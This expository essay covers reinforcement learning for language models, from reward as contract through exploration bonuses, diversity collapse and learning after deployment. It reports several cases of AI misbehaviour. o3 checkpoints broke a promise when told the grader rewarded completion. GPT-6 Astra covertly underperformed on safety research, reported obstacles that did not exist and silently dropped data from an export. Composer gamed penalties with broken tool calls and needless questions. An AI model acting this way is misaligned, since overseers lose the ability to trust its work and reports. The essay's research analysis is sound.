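The best-known argument for treating reward as a kind of contract comes from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). It draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which deals with agreements that don't cover every circumstance that matters. Reward functions have gaps too, because their designers, like people writing contracts, cannot foresee or describe everything they care about. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room walks around a vase in his path even if his contract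 doesn't mention it, because custom and law supply the missing term, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some equivalent of the social rules that fill gaps in human contracts.

That argument doesn't depend on how the robot works internally. It shows that a reward can be as incomplete as a contract, but not that the robot responds to a reward the way a worker responds to pay.

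The argument against that further step is that a system can reliably earn high rewards without aiming for them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits this point to Turner (2022) and cites a game-playing system whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The system learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, and the robot doesn't need to predict or want the reward for this to happen.

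But training can also select for systems that pursue reward. Redwood Research describes a reward-seeking motivation as one that makes a system favour whichever actions it expects to score well. A system with this motivation would do well on most tasks, so the theoretical argument cannot rule it out. Experiments are needed to find out whether models develop it.

### Evidence of reward-seeking

A model that seeks reward and one that seeks to help its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy switches to the style it associates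 with the grader, its beliefs about the grader's preferences must be influencing it. The documents covered users' preferences too because a model told only about the grader might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the developer. In most tests it correctly identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

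They then applied it to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The models' choices between users, developers and the law changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

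A second test examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. Neither version received a reward during the test, so the late version was responding to an expectation about reward, as an employee would respond to news of a bonus.

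These versions of o3 are not the product that OpenAI released. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues also compared original models with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in another.

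Reward-seeking may also be confined to certain situations. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed graded tasks. This version cheated on tests but refused harmful requests as firmly as the ordinary one, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and placed a grader in view. Recently released models cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark in which GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8 percent. However, a model that pursued reward would also stop cheating if it expected the grader to notice.

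### Why varied training may favour it

Researchers have begun to study mathematically why some traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

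Training on many kinds of task can reinforce a general habit more than a specialised one. As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 rounds of training are divided equally among ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 rounds of reinforcement, while the habit of working out what the grader will check can get all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the specialised habit gets only 10 rounds, while the general one can still get 1,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if such reasoning is very rare at the start. The amount of variety required follows roughly a power law in how rare the reasoning was initially.

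The same calculation applies to any habit that is useful everywhere, including working out what the user wants, provided that the grader rewards it. Variety gives reward-seeking an edge over that habit only where what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants. The o3 experiment doesn't test the hypothesis because it compared earlier with later training rather than narrow with varied training.

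### Withheld effort

Hidden effort in the economic sense requires someone who gains by doing less. A company that runs an AI service on a client's behalf fits this description, because it pays for the computing. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that receives a share of the value of its work and secretly chooses which language model to use and how much text the model may generate while reasoning. Accuracy rises towards a ceiling M as the model generates more text. If τ is the smallest share at which using the model is worthwhile, then at a share α

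accuracy = M(1 − τ/α)

client's best share = √τ, if the client can specify the model.

Suppose a cheap model has a ceiling of 60 percent and a τ of 0.01, while a better one has a ceiling of 80 percent and a τ of 0.04. If the client could check which model was running, it would ask for the better one, pay the agent a 20 percent share and keep the equivalent of 51.2 points of accuracy. If the client can't check, the agent would run the cheap model at that share, because it gains 9.6 points by doing so and only 7.6 by running the better one. The agent would switch to the better model only if its share reached about 38 percent, which would leave the client with about 44.3 points. The client therefore does best to offer 10 percent and accept the cheap model, which leaves it with 48.6 points.

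In this example the company, not the language model, bears the private cost. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a model can also withhold effort when nobody saves anything by it. According to the passages quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They then built pairs of coding tasks. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that the tasks in each pair had the same technical content and differed only in the names, comments and documentation, which presented the work as either safety or capabilities research.

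Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16 percent under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed about the same share under both. OpenAI then removed several kinds of attempt to see how much of Astra's gap would remain.

| Attempts excluded, cumulatively | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
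| Explicit decisions in the written reasoning to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
| Any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

This suggests that ethical doubts explain most of the gap, but the last step may exaggerate their role. Attempts that failed for other reasons might also contain more hesitation, so removing them would shrink the gap even if doubt had not caused the failures. Instructions to be careful increased the gap by half, which supports the same conclusion as the exclusions and does not depend on sorting attempts after the fact.

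Astra also secretly withheld help in daily work at OpenAI, though its written reasoning rarely revealed this. It explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 percent of safety requests and 0.11 percent of capabilities requests. In one case, a researcher asked it to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and chose not to mention the omission in its summary.

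The action was hidden, as in moral hazard, but the likely cause was not a wish to save effort. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was concealing its abilities or strategically obstructing research, though it could not rule out motives that were absent from the model's written reasoning. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one grader scored secret withholding above both open refusal and full help. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the problem. If it did contribute, the designer would need to score open refusal above secret withholding, since raising the reward for all completed work would not fix the problem.

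### Which contract results carry over

If training only selects among behaviours, the results about private costs, limited liability and the right to quit do not apply, and neither do the rents that make exploration expensive for an employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about unmeasured work still applies. A program-repair model rewarded only for passing tests will tend to lose any habit that takes time away from passing them, such as writing clear explanations, even if it has no preference for one activity over another.

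Later results still matter, since training can favour an early experiment only if the return includes the rewards it made possible. Manso's insight about which results are the best evidence of exploration can also reduce the number of episodes needed to compare plans. With a reward of 1 per success, the exploring plan's advantage of 0.085 is small compared with the variation between episodes, so a designer would need about 620 episodes each of the exploring plan and the known method before the difference reached twice its standard error. If the rewards were Manso's payments of 9.04 for two successes and 4 for a success after a failure, about 100 of each would be enough. But those payments would also favour exploration in some cases where it isn't worthwhile, so the designer would still have to judge the plans by their total successes.

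If a model does pursue reward, its expectations also matter, and an announced reward might lead it to try something it had never done. Selection alone cannot achieve this. However, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. Such a model is like a worker in the last period of his contract, and will explore only if the later gains arrive within the episode.

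Most of the economic theory of long relationships would apply to a model that aimed to increase its rewards in later episodes. It would have a reason to explore early, but also a reason to perform below its ability so that its designer would set easier standards. A promise about later rewards would influence it only if it expected the designer to keep the promise. The model would still have no inherent reason to avoid effort, so the part of Manso's contract that deters shirking would be necessary only if training had given it a reason to do less.

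## Rewarding exploration during training

A designer who wants an AI system to explore can add a reward for exploring to the reward for finishing the task, or leave the task reward unchanged and credit an early attempt with the later successes it makes possible, much as Manso's contract delays pay until the second result. Either way, the system has to try the new method by chance before training can strengthen it.

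### Bonuses for novelty

An *exploration bonus* is extra reward for visiting or trying something new. The simplest kind depends on a count. If n is the number of times the system has been in a situation or used a method, and β is a constant that the designer chooses, then

bonus = β/√n

Suppose the program-repair model has used the known method 10,000 times and the new one never, and β is 0.5. The known method earns 0.5 on average plus a bonus of 0.005. The new method earns 0.45 on average plus a bonus that starts at 0.5 and shrinks with each use. A learner that always picks the method with the higher average total will use the new one 82 times before the bonus is too small to make up the difference. If the new method were good for every program, the learner would see a success rate of about 90 percent in those 82 trials and would keep using the method without a bonus.

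If the method's true success rate is only 45 percent, the learner stops using it. The bonus has then made the learner explore during training without making the finished policy explore.

Counting works badly for language models because they seldom write the same long text twice, so almost every output has a count of one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the substitutes. Some methods reward improbable words, and some estimate how often the model has produced a similar line of reasoning. Others use the model's confidence instead of novelty, for example by penalising high certainty on difficult problems. Yang and colleagues note that nobody has compared these methods on a shared benchmark.

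### When noise earns the bonus

If a screen shows a new random image at every step, a system that counts how often it has seen each image earns the full β every time it looks. With β at 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, watching the screen forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, more than the reward of 1 for repairing a program. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*.

A bonus for prediction error has the same weakness. Suppose a second model predicts what the system will see next, and the bonus is β times the squared error. The best forecast for a fair coin is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on every toss, so the system receives 0.25β per toss for as long as it keeps tossing. Incoherent text is the counterpart of the random screen in language models. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can raise its novelty score under word-level bonuses by writing such text.

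A reward for *learning progress* pays for the reduction in error instead:

bonus = β × (prediction error before the experience − prediction error after it)

For the coin, this is zero on average because the forecast cannot improve. For a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off, looking reduces the error from 0.25 to zero, so the system earns 0.25β the first time it looks and nothing afterwards.

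However, a system could earn this reward for progress that isn't useful, such as memorising a telephone directory. The designer also has to subtract reward when predictions get worse. Otherwise a system could gain by forgetting and relearning the same fact, like the cutter who collected a bonus for improvement by alternating between low and high output.

### Shaping the reward without changing the best policy

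*Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards to guide a system towards a goal that it would seldom reach by chance. A designer might give the program-repair model a reward of 0.3 for reproducing a fault, since this is usually a step towards fixing it. But if the model earns this reward every time, it could keep reproducing the fault without ever fixing it.

*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

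extra reward = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

where γ is the discount factor. When training adds up these rewards over an episode of T steps, everything in the middle cancels and leaves γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation). If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the total is −Φ(first situation) whatever the system does. Ng, Harada and Russell used this in 1999 to prove that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

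In the repair example, suppose that the potential is 0.3 once the model has reproduced the fault and zero otherwise, and that γ is 0.9. The model receives a reward of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for reproducing the fault. If the episode ends on the next step, the model loses 0.3, which discounting reduces to 0.27. The gain and loss cancel, but the training process gets an earlier signal that reproducing the fault was a good move.

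The same cancellation means that potential-based shaping cannot make exploration worthwhile when it does not already improve the return. With one fault per episode, the new method remains worse, at 0.45 against 0.5, whatever potential the designer chooses. A lasting bonus can make the new method the best choice, sometimes with bad results. In one-fault episodes, any bonus above 0.05 per use does this, and the success rate falls from 50 to 45 percent. In episodes with two faults that respond to the same method, exploring is already the best plan, but a bonus above about 0.34 per use would make the model stay with the new method even after it fails. The model would then repair 0.9 faults on average instead of 1.085.

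A count-based bonus does less lasting harm if the count covers the whole of training, because the bonus then fades. It never fades if the count resets every episode.

Even a tiny bonus can have a large effect in group relative policy optimisation. The usual version of this method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts at a program fail and half of them earn a novelty bonus of 0.1. After the division, the novel attempts score 1 and the others −1. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same scores, because only the bonus differs between the attempts. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) cites work by Wang in which this effect made agents collapse, while the same signal helped when the designer added it separately from the reward.

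### Diversity collapse

Designers often add an exploration term to counter *diversity collapse*, a side effect of ordinary training in which a model succeeds more often on its first try but solves fewer problems when it has many tries. This happens because the correct solutions the model already tends to produce appear in the sample most often, so training strengthens them most and other correct solutions become rare.

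Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average first-try success rate on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while its success rate within 256 independent tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

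Chen and colleagues explain the fall by looking at where training spends its effort. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 256 tries, a model that succeeds on one try in 50 has a 99.4 percent chance of solving a problem at least once. Raising its success rate to one in two adds almost nothing to that chance, whereas raising it from one in 1,000 to one in 50 adds about 77 percentage points. During training, however, the model makes only eight attempts per problem, so training mostly finds and reinforces solutions to problems that the model can already solve. By the end of the run, the model solved 64 percent of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16 percent.

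To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight. Under ordinary group comparison, the model would learn nothing from these problems, because every attempt's score equals the group's average. The researchers therefore gave each failure a negative score, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely and all other responses more likely. On the difficult benchmarks, success within 256 tries then rose above that of the original model.

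Their full method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. On the 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it raised success within 256 tries from 53.3 percent in the original model to 63.3 percent. That is only three more problems out of 30, but on the larger OlympiadBench the method matched the original model at 78.5 percent, while one standard method dropped to 68.7 percent. Its first-try success rate was lower, at 37.1 percent compared with 39.6 percent for group relative policy optimisation. Simply stopping after five passes also preserved much of the success within 256 tries.

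The attempts in these tests are independent, so the model cannot use one failure to choose its next attempt. Success within 256 attempts therefore measures how many different solutions are available to discover during training, but it doesn't show that the finished model explores.

### Entropy terms

The oldest remedy for a narrowing policy is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards randomness in the policy's choices. Entropy is

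H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and the sum covers all actions. It is zero when the policy always does the same thing and largest when every action is equally likely. If the designer adds βH to the average reward, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(average reward/β).

With one fault per episode, the program-repair model should therefore use the new method 38 percent of the time when β is 0.1, but only 0.7 percent when β is 0.01. A high β produces many trials of the new method during training, but the model chooses between methods randomly, without taking earlier results into account.

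Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, object that entropy rewards variety among wrong answers as readily as variety among right ones. Suppose that one model splits its attempts equally between two correct solutions, while another gives a single correct solution half the time and spreads the rest over 50 different mistakes. The first has an entropy of 0.69 and the second 2.65, so a plain entropy bonus favours the second. Fu and colleagues count only correct answers:

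effective entropy = −Σ r(a) π(a) log π(a)

where r(a) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first model now scores 0.69 and the second 0.35.

A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.9 percent accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks with no entropy term, 59.2 percent with the plain term and 61.1 percent with effective entropy. A smaller model improved by similar amounts, and in three repeated runs both models still scored higher with effective entropy than with no entropy term. Because higher accuracy alone could make a model appear more varied, the researchers also compared only correct solutions, taking eight per problem from each of two models. The model trained with effective entropy used 2.68 distinct strategies on average, compared with 2.31 for the one trained without an entropy term. The researchers did not report this comparison for the plain entropy term.

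Checking for correctness is impossible when nobody knows the right answer. Hwang and Hwang study models that train on their own majority answer. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with most of its group. Without an exploration term, such a model soon gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

They find that a bonus for rare answers prevents this if its coefficient is above 1/log(G − 1), where G is the number of attempts in a group. For example, one answer in a group of 16 might differ from the other 15. If the bonus is c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, the odd answer gets c × log 15 more bonus than each of the others but misses the reward of 1. Its total is higher than theirs if c is above 1/log 15, or about 0.37. If the designer adds the bonus after dividing by the standard deviation, c has to be two to three times as large.

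In the paper's experiment on mathematical problems, the exploration bonus raised the share of problems solved within 32 tries but lowered the share solved on the first try. The paper also proves that exploration which treats all answers alike cannot correct a model whose most common answer is wrong, because it doesn't change which answers are more common than others. It can only keep the right answer among the samples so that another method can pick it out.

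### Counting reward across attempts

A *cross-episode return* credits an early attempt with the rewards of later attempts at the same task. It needs no special reward for novelty, because an attempt gets extra credit only if it reveals something useful.

The table shows the average return in the two-method example when each success earns 1 and computing costs are ignored. Here γ is the discount factor between attempts.

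| What the return counts | Known method throughout | Exploring plan | When exploring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One episode | 0.5 | 0.45 | Never |
| Two episodes | 0.5 + 0.5γ | 0.45 + 0.635γ | γ above about 0.37 |
| Two episodes, ending at the first success | 0.5 + 0.25γ | 0.45 + 0.275γ | Never |

The two-episode threshold of 0.37 is the same as for a worker on a piece rate when both methods take equal effort. Subtracting computing costs would raise it to eight-ninths, as effort does for the self-employed cutter. The system also needs some memory of the first attempt. Without it, the system cannot keep the new method after a success and drop it after a failure, so using the known method twice is better at any discount factor.

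If the trial ends at the first success, the model never gets to reuse a new method that works. It only needs to succeed once, preferably early, and the new method is more likely to fail than the known one. Allowing more attempts does not make the new method worth trying, because each use of it in place of the known method raises the chance that every attempt fails.

Exploration can earn a higher return under this rule if a failure shows what to do next. Suppose a diagnostic attempt repairs a program 30 percent of the time, and when it fails, it reveals the cause of the fault, so the next attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time. Its return is 0.3 + 0.63γ, which is higher than the known method's 0.5 + 0.25γ if γ is above about 0.53. With no discounting, a model that starts with the diagnostic attempt succeeds on the first try 30 percent of the time instead of 50, but it succeeds within two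 tries 93 percent of the time instead of 75.

### LaMer

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaMer, a method for training language models that is built on this kind of return. Each trial gives the model up to three attempts at a task, all from the same starting position, and ends when the model succeeds. After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong and a plan for the next one. Its parameters stay fixed during the trial, so it can adapt only through these notes and the record of its earlier attempts.

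For an action at step t of attempt n, the return is

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + γg(n + 1, 0) + γ²g(n + 2, 0) + …

where g(n, t) is the discounted reward from step t to the end of attempt n, and g(n + 1, 0) is the whole return of the next attempt. The researchers usually set γ to 0.6. If the model succeeds only on its third attempt, its actions in the first therefore still get 0.36 of the credit. Training also rewards the written reflection according to how well the next attempt goes.

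Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a game of avoiding hidden mines (MineSweeper) and simulated online shopping (Webshop). The table compares LaMer with the most successful of four ordinary training methods, which used the same number of attempts per update.

| Task | Training | Success on first attempt | Success within two | Success within three |
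|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper, the ordinary model won only about 6 percent of the games it had lost at first when given more attempts, compared with 54 percent for the LaMer model. A lost game shows where some of the mines are, so it resembles the diagnostic attempt in the program-repair example. The LaMer model would still be the worse choice for a user who allows only one attempt.

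Exploration is probably not the only reason for the gains. In Sokoban the whole board is visible from the start, which leaves nothing hidden to discover, yet success rose by 13.5 percentage points between the first attempt and the third. The model must also have learned to correct its plans, and reflection was important for this. When the model could see its earlier moves but not its written reflections, its success within three Sokoban attempts was only 34.8 percent, below that of ordinary training. It did slightly better with reflections alone than with both moves and reflections.

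The best discount factor was about 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop and about 0.9 for MineSweeper, where early information is presumably more useful. Training took about twice as long as usual because the model had to make its attempts one after another instead of in parallel.

What the model learned carried over to some new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. The LaMer model succeeded at 81.0 percent of one kind and 50.2 percent of the other, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 percent after ordinary training.

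### Training models to look around first

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration directly. They placed models in three simulated environments with no task except to find out as much as they could in up to 100 steps. Each environment had a list of things worth discovering, such as places, objects and ways of using them. A model's coverage is the share of that list it found.

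Qwen3-4B covered 28.5 percent on average before further training and 18.8 percent after reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion. Coverage fell only slightly in the household simulation, from 35.5 to 32.8 percent, but roughly halved in the other two environments, partly because the trained model stopped exploring sooner. For Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, coverage fell from 22.2 to 12.6 percent.

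Stronger models did not necessarily have this problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5 percent without any special training by Ye and colleagues. When the researchers gave Claude's notes to the original Qwen3-4B, its task success rose by 8.6 percentage points. Notes from Qwen3-4B's own, poorer exploration lowered its success by 2.2 points.

Ye and colleagues then trained models on five attempts at ordinary tasks for every one at free exploration, and rewarded exploration by its coverage. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average task success in the three environments, with and without a period of exploration beforehand.

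| Further training | Starts the task at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Mixed | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Mixed training improved task success even when the model had no time to explore beforehand, perhaps partly because the model reacted better when something went wrong. Among failed attempts, the share of repeated actions was 24.9 percent after mixed training, compared with 63.4 percent after task-only training. Training on exploration alone never rewarded finishing a task, but it still more than doubled task success, perhaps because the model learned which commands work.

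Rewarding coverage avoids two weaknesses of novelty bonuses. Random noise earns nothing because it is not on the list of things to discover, and the coverage reward applies only in separate exploration attempts, so it cannot compete with the reward for finishing a task. But someone has to draw up the list, which is possible for a simulation and much harder for a company's whole software system or an open scientific question.

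A model can also explore too much. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) tested models that explored without judging whether they needed to. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps, exploring this way lowered the scores of LaMer-trained models of three sizes by 3.3 to 4.9 points. Results for models trained in other ways were mixed.

Their remedy is to reward an exploratory step only if the information should help. A separately trained model estimates how useful the agent's notes are for completing the task from its present position. With q for that estimate,

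reward = the larger of q(present notes) and γ²q(present notes plus the new observation)

The factor γ² accounts for the two steps needed to look at something and then use it. With γ at 0.9, exploring adds to the reward only if the new observation makes the notes at least 23 percent more useful. Hua and colleagues report gains of 20 to 60 percent over existing methods with about 30 percent more training. Their method needs no list of things to discover, but it depends on the accuracy of q. If the estimate is too high for a useless observation, training will reward the agent for collecting it.

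### Is a bonus necessary?

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found no sign that a bonus for exploration was necessary. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. The hardest questions required two searches, such as one to find a film's director and then one to find the director's nationality. The researchers rewarded one version of the model only for correct answers. They gave another version an additional 0.1 whenever an attempt retrieved a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved.

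With 64 tries per question and up to five searches per try, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions, the version trained without a bonus solved 81, and the version trained with a bonus solved 78. But a computer memory conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 training steps, and the run without a bonus had also reached only 78 after 850 steps. The difference between the two versions may therefore come entirely from the length of training, and Zhai and colleagues call the comparison indicative, not definitive.

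Even the improvement without a bonus is uncertain. The model trained without a bonus solved five questions that the original model could not, and failed one that the original could. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22 percent of the time. The trained model's first-try success rate was slightly lower than the original's, at 33.5 percent compared with 36.3 percent.

A bonus also had little room to help in this experiment. Each question came with only ten documents, eight of them irrelevant, so the bonus often rewarded the model for reading something useless. The original model already produced about 40 different search sequences in 64 tries, and training without a bonus raised this to about 45. In the environments that Ye and colleagues used, however, the open models initially missed most of what there was to find, and task-only training made them miss more. A designer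 could therefore measure how widely a model explores before deciding whether to reward exploration. If the model already tries many approaches, a novelty bonus is more likely to reward irrelevant variety than to uncover a better method.

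## Exploration after deployment and who pays for it

Even a model that explored widely in training will meet programs, customers and software that its training did not include. It can keep learning from them, but its experiments now take up a real user's time and sometimes leave a fault unrepaired. Whether that user benefits depends on how long the model retains what it learned.

### Three ways to learn in use

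A program-repair model can learn within a single task, for example by using the result of its attempt on a program's first fault to choose a method for the second. Training on a cross-episode return encourages this. The model loses what it learned when the task ends, so the user who bears the risk of the trial also gets the benefit.

The model can also keep notes on what it learned and look them up when a similar task arrives, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Alternatively, its developer can collect the results of many tasks and use them to update the weights. Either way, the lesson remains available after the task ends, and most of the benefit goes to people who took no risk.

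In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested notes on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The agent attempted each task four times and could always search about 700 policy documents. In one condition, it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table gives the average success rate per attempt.

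| Model | No notes | Notes from verdicts | Notes from corrections | Notes written by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks without notes. It solved 5 of these with notes based on verdicts and 22 with notes based on corrections. A verdict of failure rules out one approach, but the agent still has to explore to find a better one. A correction makes exploration unnecessary because somebody else has already found the answer.

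When an agent built up its own notes, the first customer with each problem gained nothing. Mistral Large solved 3.1 percent of tasks on all four attempts whether it had no notes, notes from verdicts or notes from corrections, because an agent that learns from a failure has already failed one of the attempts. When it started with Claude's complete notes, it solved 9.3 percent on all four. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the note-keeping system, and they ran each condition only once. Their feedback was always correct, whereas real customers sometimes give wrong feedback.

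### A reward for each accepted suggestion

Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, updates weights from its users' reactions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward that Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, uses as an illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts,

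expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours showing a suggestion only when that chance is above 25 percent.

Training has to compare different choices, so Cursor's model behaves partly at random while programmers are using it for work. Training also needs results from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each version to users and collects the data for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours.

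The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79, so the gain came almost entirely from fewer unwanted suggestions.

This reward covers a single step, so it leaves out the value of what a suggestion reveals about the programmer. Suppose that a suggestion has a 20 percent chance of acceptance, and that the programmer's reaction would show which naming style he prefers, raising the chance of acceptance for each of the next ten suggestions by 2 percentage points. Showing the suggestion lowers expected reward by 0.05 now and would add 0.2 later, but the reward counts only the loss of 0.05. It therefore discourages the model from exploring with any individual user, even though Cursor's training process explores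 across millions of them.

### When training rewards caution

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training cycle of about five hours for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which carries out longer tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from real use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, checks the new version on a set of tests and releases it. Programmers are harder to simulate than their computers, and training on real use avoids the errors of a simulated user.

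In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded attempts with invalid calls, and Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Selection could produce this behavior without any reasoning by the model, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as something the model figured out. If valid attempts at a hard task usually earn a penalty, training makes them less likely, and everything that escapes the penalty, including broken calls, becomes more likely. Cursor fixed the problem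 by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose the reward is 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user rejects, and 0 for a question. An edit with a 40 percent chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking is better. Users would often want this. But the reward never penalized questions, however many Composer had already asked, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline and changed the reward.

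A manager who could be fired over a failed project has the same reason to commission another study instead of starting the project. In Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment, people threatened with dismissal stayed close to the recipe they had. Composer had an even safer option than a known method, because a question could not fail. Rewarding successful edits more would make it ask fewer questions, but would also encourage reckless edits. A more precise remedy would be to score the whole exchange, adding credit for a question when the answer leads to a better edit and deducting some when it only wastes the user's time.

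Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who want their work done will notice. This holds only for failures users can see. If Composer writes code with a security flaw that nobody spots, the edit stays in the program and counts as a success.

### Matching drivers to riders

Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, has used reinforcement learning in its matching system since 2021. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that the obvious rule, sending the nearest driver, takes no account of where the trip will leave that driver. The new system estimates V, the amount a driver can expect to earn over the following hours from a given place and time. Ignoring cancellations, it values a trip at

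fare + γᵈV(destination) − V(present position)

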